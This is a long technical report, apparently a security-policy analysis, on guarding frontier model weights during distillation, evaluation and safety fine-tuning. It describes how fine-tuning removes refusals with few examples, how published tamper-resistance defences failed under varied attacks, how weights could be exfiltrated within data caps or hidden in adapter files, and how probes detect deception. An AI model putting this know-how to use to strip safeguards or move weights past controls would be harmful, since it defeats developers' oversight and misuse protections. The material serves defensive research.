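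Most tokens on the list have almost no chance of coming next, so many developers keep only the top few. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), a cache of the top 64 takes 384 bytes per token, or 6 bytes per entry. At that rate, the top 20 take 120 bytes. The table compares the formats for a teacher with 61 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers, all at 16 bits. The last column uses RAND's SL4 cap of 5 percent a year for a 2 TB model.

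| What the teacher returns | Size per token | Size for 5 million tokens | Tokens under a cap of 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 3 bytes | 15 MB | 33 billion |
| Log-probability of one token | 4 bytes | 20 MB | 25 billion |
| Top 20 probabilities | 120 bytes | 600 MB | 833 million |
| Last hidden state | 14 KB | 72 GB | 7 million |
| All probabilities | 400 KB | 2 TB | 250,000 |
| Hidden states of every layer | 874 KB | 4.4 TB | 114,000 |

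Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy run on an 8-billion-parameter student used about 77,000 prompts, with four answers to each. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the teacher's single-token scores would total about 5 GB, which would fit under the yearly cap. The full lists of scores would total about 490 TB, the size of almost 250 copies of the model.

The amount of text matters as much as the format. Peng and colleagues needed 58.6 petabytes for full outputs on 100 billion tokens. Keeping at most the top 100 entries per token, and often fewer, reduced this to about 15 TB, which is still more than seven times the size of a 2 TB model. Distillation during pre-training uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, so it has to run close to the teacher even when only the top entries are kept.

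Researchers disagree about how much shorter lists hurt the student. *CSD* (2026) reports that keeping only the top 128 entries lowered a small student's average benchmark score by just 0.25 points and halved the time per training step. Peng and colleagues also found little difference between list lengths. But in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a top-128 list raised the student's loss by 0.11, which increases perplexity by about 12 percent. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* measured the student's distance from the teacher on new text and found that no list of up to 4,096 entries matched the full one. Benchmark scores are less sensitive than that distance, which may explain much of the disagreement. The choice of models mattered more than the list length. With one pair, going from 64 entries to 1,024 cut the distance from 0.825 to 0.731, while a student closer in size to its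 teacher had a distance of 0.430 with 64 entries.

### Which variants have to run beside the teacher

DeepSeek's engineers wanted the full lists but found them too large to save even on disk, so they stored the teacher's last hidden state for each token instead. When the student needed a list, the program rebuilt it from the hidden state using the teacher's final matrix, called the prediction head. For a 200,000-token vocabulary, the hidden state is 28 times smaller than the list. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another system, KDFlow, that also sends hidden states and recomputes the scores on the student's side.

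Storing the teacher's final hidden states instead of its full probability lists saves storage but requires more access, because the student's machines then need the teacher's prediction head. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000, that matrix has about 0.9 billion weights, or 1.8 GB at 16 bits. Full probability lists would expose nearly as much, because every list comes from multiplying the same matrix by 7,168 numbers. Someone who collected a little over 7,168 lists, about 1.8 GB, could work out the matrix approximately, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

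Full-vocabulary matching, hidden-state matching and joint training should therefore run inside the enclave. Distillation from text or single-token scores could run outside it, and so could top-20 distillation on up to a few hundred million tokens. On-policy distillation normally keeps the teacher available throughout, because the student's answers change as it learns. The offline version in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores a fixed set of answers once and then trains without the teacher. One export of those scores could then serve many experiments, although the student would be learning from answers it may no longer give.

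Stand-in weights are of limited use for designing these caches. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* tested hidden states rounded to 8 bits. The rounding error was 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ with an artificial teacher and 2 × 10⁻⁴ with a real one, nearly eight million times larger. An engineer who chose the precision using an artificial teacher would miss the larger error, so the final test needs the real teacher, or at least a trained model like it.

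A cache of teacher outputs also needs its own protection. An engineer who may export top-20 lists on any text can collect the material to train an imitation of the model, and the imitation would learn more from those lists than from the answers an outsider can collect. The export tool should therefore count tokens as well as bytes, and record which student each export is for.

### Distillation inside AI companies

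The best public record of internal distillation comes from companies that release weights, and most of it is recent. DeepSeek used distillation to merge models rather than shrink them. It trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for one final model. On-policy distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for its previous model.

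The training program loaded the teachers' weights from central storage as needed. No engineer had to read them, but the job required a complete model for every teacher. If each had 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ten of them at 4 bits would take up 8 TB. A developer that guards its weights would have to protect every teacher as carefully as the final model.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a clearer case of shrinking a model. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (Meta, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Meta's larger Muse Spark for use on consumer hardware. Verdict reports that Meta used distillation at two stages. In pre-training, the student learned from Muse Spark's output scores on a mix of data similar to the teacher's. In the last stage, Meta combined on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning and training on example answers.

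### How much capability the student keeps

A small student model can keep substantial reasoning skill from its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab cites an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 86 percent on AIME 2024 after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Stored at 4 bits per weight, that model takes up 4 GB. These results date from 2025, and scores on one well-known mathematics test are weak evidence of ability on harder or longer work.

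Facts seem harder to fit into a small model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek pre-trained both on about the same amount of text, so comparing their base versions gives an idea of what the smaller size costs, although it isn't a test of distillation:

| Benchmark | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 |
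| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 |

Song and Zheng review experiments that support the same conclusion. In artificial tasks, on-policy distillation taught students to combine steps in new ways more readily than it taught them facts they had never seen. A thief who stole a student might therefore get much of the teacher's problem-solving ability but less of its specialist knowledge, some of which a search engine could replace.

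A stronger teacher doesn't always help. Song and Zheng describe pre-training experiments in which, as teachers got better, a student of fixed size and training budget first improved and then got worse. Doubleword, which offers Muse Glimmer, lists the model's score on an "intelligence index" as 35 in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The page doesn't state the version of the index, so the score can't show what share of Muse Spark's ability Muse Glimmer retained.

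### The student as a target

Sending a 4-bit copy of a 30-billion-parameter student at 1 megabit per second would take about 33 hours, so a thief could finish over a weekend.

| Model at 4 bits | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 9 hours | 15 days |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 33 hours | 55 days |
| 284 billion, as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 GB | 13 days | 1.4 years |
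| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 46 days | 5 years |

Tightening the cap doesn't solve this. To make stealing the 30-billion-parameter student take 20 years, the developer would have to limit all outgoing data to 750 MB a year, which a single channel at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour would use up in 11 weeks. The student would also be easy for a thief to run. Meta tested a 17 GB version of Muse Glimmer on MacBooks, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs at least one server.

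Developers don't necessarily protect a student the way they protect its teacher. Verdict reports that Meta published Muse Glimmer's weights after assessing the model under Meta's own safety framework, but had not yet published Muse Spark's. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta also planned an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, so this difference may not last. Companies that keep their models closed have published little about how they guard unreleased students.

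Judging a student by its own abilities, as Meta did, makes sense if the developer tests it before its weights leave the enclave. A dangerous teacher's student may be harmless, in which case strict controls would waste effort. But it may also keep the skill that made the teacher dangerous, especially if the developer distilled it for a narrow purpose such as finding software flaws. Until the tests are done, the student needs the same protection as its teacher. An outbound limit suited to the teacher barely slows the theft of the smaller student, so that protection has to come mainly from other controls, such as denying the training job any route to outside networks and requiring two people to approve each transfer of the student's weights.

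## Which evaluations need more than the model's answers?

Developers test every version of a model, including quantized copies and distilled students. Many testing programs start by loading the weights, but few need to. An evaluation uses the model's text, its token probabilities, or its activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer), and a developer can provide all three without handing over the weights.

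### What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is a program that runs a model through a set of tests and computes the scores. *Concepts & Architecture* explains how lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source harness, does this. The harness loads a dataset, turns each row into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. It then cleans up the response, for instance by picking the final answer out of a longer text, and compares it with the correct answer. Finally, it averages the results into a score with a standard error.

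Only one of these steps involves the model, and it takes two main forms. In some tasks the model writes text until it reaches a stopping point. In multiple-choice tasks it often writes nothing. The harness instead sends the question with each possible answer attached and asks how probable the answer's tokens are:

score = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …

Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each. Their log-probabilities sum to −1.61 and −2.04, so the harness picks the first answer. Some evaluators divide by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long answers, which gives −0.80 and −0.51, so the second answer wins. The choice of rule can change a model's score, which is one reason evaluators want exact control of the settings. But both rules use the same returned log-probabilities, so an evaluator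 can switch between them without access to the weights.

NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* notes that probability scoring suits base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions. It is also more reproducible than sampling text, though rounding can still change the scores slightly.

An evaluator who loads the weights on their own machine can easily choose the batch size and number format, avoid network delays, and read every probability. The quick-start example in lm-evaluation-harness's documentation does this with GPT-2, a small public model. Commercial chat services often can't replace this setup. According to lm-evaluation-harness's *API Model Backend*, probability-scored tasks work only with completion endpoints, which continue a given text, not chat endpoints, which reply to messages. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* also requires the endpoint to support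 "echo", an option that returns the prompt's tokens, so the harness can read the probability of an answer it supplied. These are features of the serving software, and a developer can switch them on for its evaluators.

### Text, probabilities and activations

| What the evaluation reads | Example | Interface that would serve it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Mathematics problems, or a task that an AI agent works on for hours | Text endpoint | About 3 bytes per token |
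| Token probabilities | 14,000 questions with four options each | Completion endpoint with probabilities and echo | 280 KB for the whole test |
| Activations | A detector for signs of deception | Fixed program running beside the model | 4 bytes per answer |

The second row assumes that the endpoint returns what lm-evaluation-harness records for each option, which is a log-likelihood and a yes or no for whether the model would have chosen those tokens itself. At 5 bytes per option, the results for the whole test fit within RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour.

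This endpoint returns the single-token scores that on-policy distillation uses, so it needs a cap on tokens, as an export tool for distillation does. If each of the 56,000 requests in the example contains 150 tokens, the test uses 8.4 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's distillation run would have needed about 1.2 billion by the earlier estimate. A cap of 100 million would therefore allow eleven such tests but only 8 percent of the run. A cap doesn't work as well for evaluations of agents, which can use more tokens than the distillation run. Ten attempts at each of 200 long tasks, at a million tokens per attempt, use 2 billion. For these evaluations, the developer has to review what the evaluator submits or run the tasks itself.

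The detector in the last row is usually a probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations. For a model with Kimi K2's dimensions, a simple probe is a list of 7,168 multipliers. The evaluator fits them on examples labelled honest or deceptive. Exporting one layer's activations for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would mean sending out 7.2 GB of data, which could expose weights, as any layer outputs could. A job that fits and runs the probe inside the weight enclave returns 4 KB of scores.

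Some evaluators need more text from the model rather than numbers. Anyone checking whether a reasoning model plans to deceive its users needs its full chain of thought, but many services return only a summary of it, or nothing. A developer can provide the full version through the same text endpoint.

### When the served system differs from the model

The most serious problem with testing through an interface is not knowing what is behind it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish a model from the system around it, which can include hidden instructions and safety filters. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, and a filter blocks half the questions at random. The evaluator would measure about 30 correct answers. That may be a fair estimate of what a customer could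 get, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter and get 60.

Developers therefore need to let evaluators test both versions, and to record which one produced each score. The record could list a hash of the weights, the number format, the hidden instructions and the prompt template, and flag every answer that a filter changed or blocked. It would need a few hundred bytes per run plus one bit per answer. Anthropic's prototype for checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights could confirm the hash, but would not by itself reveal a filter.

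Rate limits cause errors that are harder to notice. At 60 requests a minute, the 56,000 requests take more than 15 hours, and at 1,000 a minute they take 56 minutes. lm-evaluation-harness can send several requests at once and retry the ones that fail. If some still time out and the evaluator counts them as wrong, the score drops, especially on hard questions, because those tend to have the longest answers.

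Testing a model during training seems to multiply the work. ByteDance, for example, converted thousands of checkpoints for evaluation. A fixed program in the enclave could load each checkpoint as the run saves it, test it and report the scores. The largest K2-Horizon run saved about 1,800 checkpoints, and the scores and standard errors for all of them on 20 tests would total 288 KB.

Outsiders also test unfinished models. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Before it released GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers had several months with snapshots from different stages of training, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. To repeat a puzzling result, an outsider needs the developer to keep that exact snapshot running, which ties up accelerators, or at least to store it and reload it on request.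 Evaluators who could download the snapshot wouldn't depend on the developer for this, which is probably the best practical argument for giving them a copy. A promise to keep tested snapshots for a year would meet most of this need.

### How much should outside evaluators see?

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that access to a model's outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. As Hurel and colleagues summarize the argument, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their assumptions shape which ones they try, and they may misjudge why the model gave an answer if they don't know its design. If a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, for example, an evaluator who tries 10,000 random inputs has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Casper and colleagues concluded that audits may need access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer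 trained it.

That is an argument for looking inside the model, and it is a good one. Taking a copy away is a separate matter, but the common vocabulary tends to run the two together. Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a task force at RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. Google supported the project. They use three grades of access, taken from a paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues:

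| Grade | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's outputs and basic documentation |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, raw reasoning, some activations, and the ability to fine-tune |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, gradients, all activations, training data and full documentation |

They then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. For theft, they rate querying a model as a medium risk and reading its internals as a high one. They call the ratings indicative because some of the threats are still hypothetical and the ratings rest partly on expert opinion.

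These categories are too coarse for deciding who may hold weights. Reading activations and reading weights get the same rating, so a probe that returns 4 KB counts the same as a 2 TB download. AL3 also groups the weights with training documents, which an evaluator could read in full without access to the weights. A developer that applied the grades literally would have to give an auditor both or neither. The framework's list of controls is more useful, because it includes enclaves for weight access and environments from which nobody can export files.

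The form of access matters because a developer can cancel a stolen access key in minutes but cannot recall leaked weights. Meta had shared its language model LLaMA only with approved outside researchers before the complete weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent in 2023. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models through an online service. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

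### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that a month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks evaluators need to know how it trained its models and how the safeguards work.

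Neither report mentions weights. But the names and shapes of the tensors in a weights file reveal most of a model's architecture, so a rule that keeps the architecture secret should also prevent raw access to the weights. If so, the deepest outside access that any leading developer has announced does not require holding the weights.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to the company's post as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The post doesn't specify whether access to a checkpoint means running it or reading its files. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi lists the claims Apollo will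 test, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Training records are relevant to the first claim, and the models' raw reasoning to the second. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the internals of models during training runs, so it needs activations as well.

Critics say that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones, whose publisher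 is suing OpenAI, cites METR's view in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

The critics in these reports ask for conversations, messages and code, and none asks for a copy of the weights. METR's standard gives outside evaluators the same access as staff. At a company where researchers work through mediated tools and audited jobs, an embedded evaluator would work the same way. If every researcher can copy a checkpoint, equal access increases the number of people who can.

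The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies fear embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. Limits on outbound data can't prevent people from sharing ideas. Measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators and barring the evaluators from working at two companies at once.

### Testing in an enclave when both sides have secrets

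Evaluators also need to keep some material secret. Publishing a set of questions about weapons is dangerous, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model on them. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data.

An enclave can hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. The evaluator encrypts the questions so that only a machine running the agreed software can decrypt them, and uses remote attestation to check which software the machine is running. The harness runs next to the model and releases the scores.

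If the enclave released only scores, the evaluator couldn't read the model's answers, which is often how people find out that a test is broken. A hundred transcripts of 10,000 tokens each take only 3 MB, so the enclave could send them to the evaluator encrypted. The developer then couldn't check them for hidden weight data and would have to rely on the size limit and on reviewing the harness beforehand. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves but describe no evaluation that has used one, so it isn't clear how well this would work with a frontier model.

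### Evaluations that don't justify holding the weights

Agent tasks, manual attempts to defeat safeguards, and benchmarks scored on the model's text or probabilities all work through an endpoint. Where speed matters, the harness can also run inside the enclave. It should run on a separate machine that can query the model but not read the weights. Tasks in lm-evaluation-harness can run Python code, even when they are defined in configuration files, so approving the harness once doesn't make every task safe. On a separate machine, a malicious task could reach only the answers and probabilities that the model returns.

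Probes and other evaluations that read activations need code on the machines that hold the weights, so they should run as audited jobs. The same applies to tests that alter activations while the model is answering, such as suppressing its internal signs of recognizing a test to see whether its behavior changes. The reviewed code changes the activations in memory, and the evaluator receives the text. Neither kind of evaluation requires giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. The harder cases are tests that change the weights themselves, such as fine-tuning a model to see whether its safeguards survive, and open-ended research on its parameters.

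## Can safety teams fine-tune against a model without holding its weights?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a safety team can't study its effects through an endpoint that only answers questions. The team has to train a copy of the model to misbehave and measure the result. A training service that keeps the weights hidden can support most of this work. It is least adequate when a developer wants to show that a safeguard will withstand attacks, because testers then need to be able to try whatever an attacker might.

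### Why train a model to misbehave

Someone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, as Nevo pointed out, and can also train it to be better at dangerous tasks. Researchers call this malicious or adversarial fine-tuning, and use "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or activations.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the resources an attacker needs.

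Testing only the finished model can also miss abilities that its refusals hide. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI fine-tuned the model, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

Few developers seem to test their models with the safeguards removed before publishing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers do so rigorously.

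### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good data and more than a million dollars' worth of GPU time. They simulated this attacker by further training a nearly finished checkpoint with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

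The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking, with a browser and a command line.

The comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

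The hacking version barely improved. It scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which more hacking practice didn't fix. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area.

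Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, which they list among the reasons a real attacker might do better. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. The published weights stay available while training methods improve, so a result from August 2025 can't set an upper limit on what someone could do with them years later.

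### Claims that safeguards survive

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning can't remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced TAR, which first scrambles the model's internal response to text about weapons, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Tamirisa's team presented TAR as the first method to withstand tests as rigorous as theirs, which included 28 simulated attackers and up to 5,000 training steps.

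Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, challenged this claim and a similar one for a method called RepNoise. The original test of RepNoise fed the attacker's data to the model in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. They report that different seeds alone could make both defences fail. Using a different training program, slightly changing the training settings, or rewording the test prompt also changed the results.

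They compare a good claim of resistance to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools failed to open the safe in 15 minutes, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is unbreakable. Claims about model safeguards had often gone beyond what the tests showed.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested TAR alongside seven other methods for removing hazardous knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured that knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for weapons expertise, on which guessing scores 25 percent. They also gave each method a score for removing the knowledge without damaging the model:

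score = (fall in hazardous knowledge − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous knowledge − chance)

| Model | Hazardous questions answered correctly | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting, which trains the model to process dangerous text in an unrelated way, looked nearly perfect before fine-tuning. It lowered the model's hazardous knowledge by 44 points and its general ability by one, for a score of 0.43 out of 0.45. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it lowered general ability by 38 points, and the model often had trouble writing fluently. Every method that left the model useful failed within 16 fine-tuning steps on 128 or fewer examples.

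### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from acquiring the kind of knowledge that unlearning methods suppress later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For the most strictly filtered one, they deleted every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious biology terms, which removed about 8 percent of the main training set.

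They then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models still had far less knowledge of the removed material than the unfiltered model, and they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't drop. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour.

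The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning a model and giving it a relevant passage defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. They point out that people who can find such passages may not need the model's help.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but after similar training the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. Half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, which would explain why only thorough deletion worked. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* also test factual knowledge, so a model that fails them might still help with practical work.

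### A larger benchmark in 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, applied the same tests to many more models. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 combinations of settings, making 7,560 trials in total. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full and convincing help).

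An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this rule, the search can find models that comply with every request but have lost much of their knowledge. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got the grader's maximum harmfulness score while its knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

Every model, including five with special defences, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Preliminary tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. TAR again did slightly better than the other defences, but its model scored 18 percent on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended version. Some defences helped against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and data that was 98 percent harmless. That suits a company that sells fine-tuning and can enforce such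 limits on its customers, but nobody can enforce them on someone who has stolen the weights.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines may tamper with it without fine-tuning it, by altering its activations as it runs, which takes much less compute than training. A safeguard that survives thousands of training steps could still fail against this kind of tampering.

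### What tampering reveals about closed models

These tests are useful even for a model that the developer never intends to publish, because a limited search through prompts can miss the most harmful prompt. Che and colleagues compared five prompt attacks with fine-tuning on 65 versions of their Llama model. The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 versions. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions.

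A developer could therefore treat the fine-tuned model's score as a deliberately high estimate of what any customer might extract. All 65 models came from one original, so the pattern may not hold for a frontier model. The estimate would also be too pessimistic if a refusal is easy to remove by fine-tuning but hard to get around with prompts.

### What a training service could carry

Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines Lab, shows how testers could do this without the weights. Thinking Machines divides the work so that the customer's script runs on an ordinary computer and the company's GPUs do the heavy calculations. The script mainly uses four commands:

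- "forward_backward" runs the model on some data and calculates the gradients.
- "optim_step" uses the gradients to update the model.
- "sample" generates text from the updated model.
- "save_state" stores a checkpoint.

Tinker offers open models, so it has no secret weights to protect, but a developer could use the same commands as the interface to a weight enclave. The tester would choose the data, the order of the examples and the learning rate without ever opening a weights file.

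Tinker trains with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone. For each large matrix W, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

W′ = W + B × A

One of Kimi K2's expert tensors has 7,168 by 2,048 weights, about 14.7 million. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two small matrices, B (7,168 by 16) and A (16 by 2,048), which together have 147,456 numbers, about 1 percent as many. The University of Virginia course page *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains that Tinker's update command changes only the adapter, and that "sample" uses the original model and the adapter together.

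| What a tampering test needs | Could a service like Tinker provide it? |
|---|---|
| Gradients on chosen data | Yes, and they can stay on the service's machines |
| Control of seeds, data order, batch size and learning rate | Yes, through the tester's own script |
| Hundreds of repeated runs | Yes, if the developer pays for the GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by sampling answers, scoring them and training on the scores |
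| Changes to every weight | Only if the service adds full fine-tuning |
| A different optimizer | Only if the service adds it |
| Changes to activations, or removal of weights and layers | No, these need an audited job |

An early version of Thinking Machines' documentation listed full fine-tuning as a future feature. A later reference page, *TrainingClient*, still describes LoRA as the typical method and Adam as the optimizer.

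LoRA seems to be enough to remove refusals. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, models fine-tuned with LoRA had an average harmfulness score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning. Most of the variations that undermined RepNoise and TAR would also work through the service, because testers could change seeds and settings freely, though they couldn't replace the service's training program.

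The evidence is weaker for other tests. Che and colleagues found that LoRA worked better on some models and full fine-tuning on others, and their cautious estimate used the better of the two. OpenAI's study could in principle run through such a service, but an enclave with no internet access would need stored web pages instead of live browsing. It's also unclear whether training an adapter could teach the model as much as OpenAI's full training software did.

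Some restrictions would barely hinder testers. The service could offer a fixed list of loss functions, like Tinker's built-in ones, or run custom losses on the tester's machine, so that user-written code has no access to the weights. It should also keep the adapters rather than let testers export them, because stolen weights could be hidden in the files. At rank 16, a set of adapters for all of Kimi K2's experts would take up about 20 GB, so exporting five such sets would use the whole yearly allowance of 100 GB. An automatic grader could run next to the model and return only scores, since the altered model's answers may themselves be dangerous.

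### Testers and security staff

Testers can fairly object that someone who stole the weights would face none of these limits. The thief could change every weight, write a new optimizer, remove layers, and keep trying for months. A test through a narrow interface would then understate the danger. Narrow tests can easily make a weak safeguard look strong, as happened with TAR and RepNoise.

Security staff can reply that testers want permission to create the most dangerous files in the company. An altered copy has no refusals and may also have been trained in biology or hacking, which saves a thief that work. How much work it saves depends on the test. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 examples to break the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model, so a thief who has the original weights gains almost nothing from a copy that has only had its refusals removed. A copy that has also had a million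 dollars of specialised training is worth much more to the thief.

An altered copy is also dangerous without being stolen. An employee who can send it questions could ask for help with a weapon, and the answer would fit in a few kilobytes, so outbound limits designed to protect terabytes of weights would not stop it.

How much access a safety team needs depends partly on what the test is for. A successful attack shows that a safeguard fails even if the tester had limited tools, but a failed attack proves little unless the tester could choose any method. Because refusals have failed in every model that Hossain and colleagues tested, a developer that guards its weights can assume that a thief would remove the refusals. It then needs one version that doesn't refuse, to measure what the model can do. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of o3 this way to approximate what an attacker could get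 from the closed model. A hosted fine-tuning service that supports LoRA can produce such a version.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights because it believes a safeguard will withstand fine-tuning needs to let a few testers write their own training code, in an isolated room or in audited jobs. The base weights need full protection until the developer decides whether to release them, since a bad result should stop the release. The copies that testers altered need the same protection after that decision too.

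### Keeping, counting and deleting altered copies

Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* train the model, so 40 trials of each would produce 320 altered versions of it. If each were a complete copy of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, they would fill 640 TB. As rank-16 adapters, they would take up about 6.5 TB, and none would work without the original weights. The developer should therefore store altered models only as adapters and combine them with the original only in memory, because permanently merging an adapter into the weights creates a complete copy with no safeguards.

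The training service is a natural place to count saved checkpoints. Baseten, for example, has one command that lists a run's checkpoints and another that downloads them. An enclave would offer only the listing command. Each "save_state" call could add an entry to the inventory that also records quantized copies, with the original model's hash, the tester's name, the purpose and a deletion date. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce a separate adapter, so those jobs should score the model in memory and save nothing unless a reviewer agrees.

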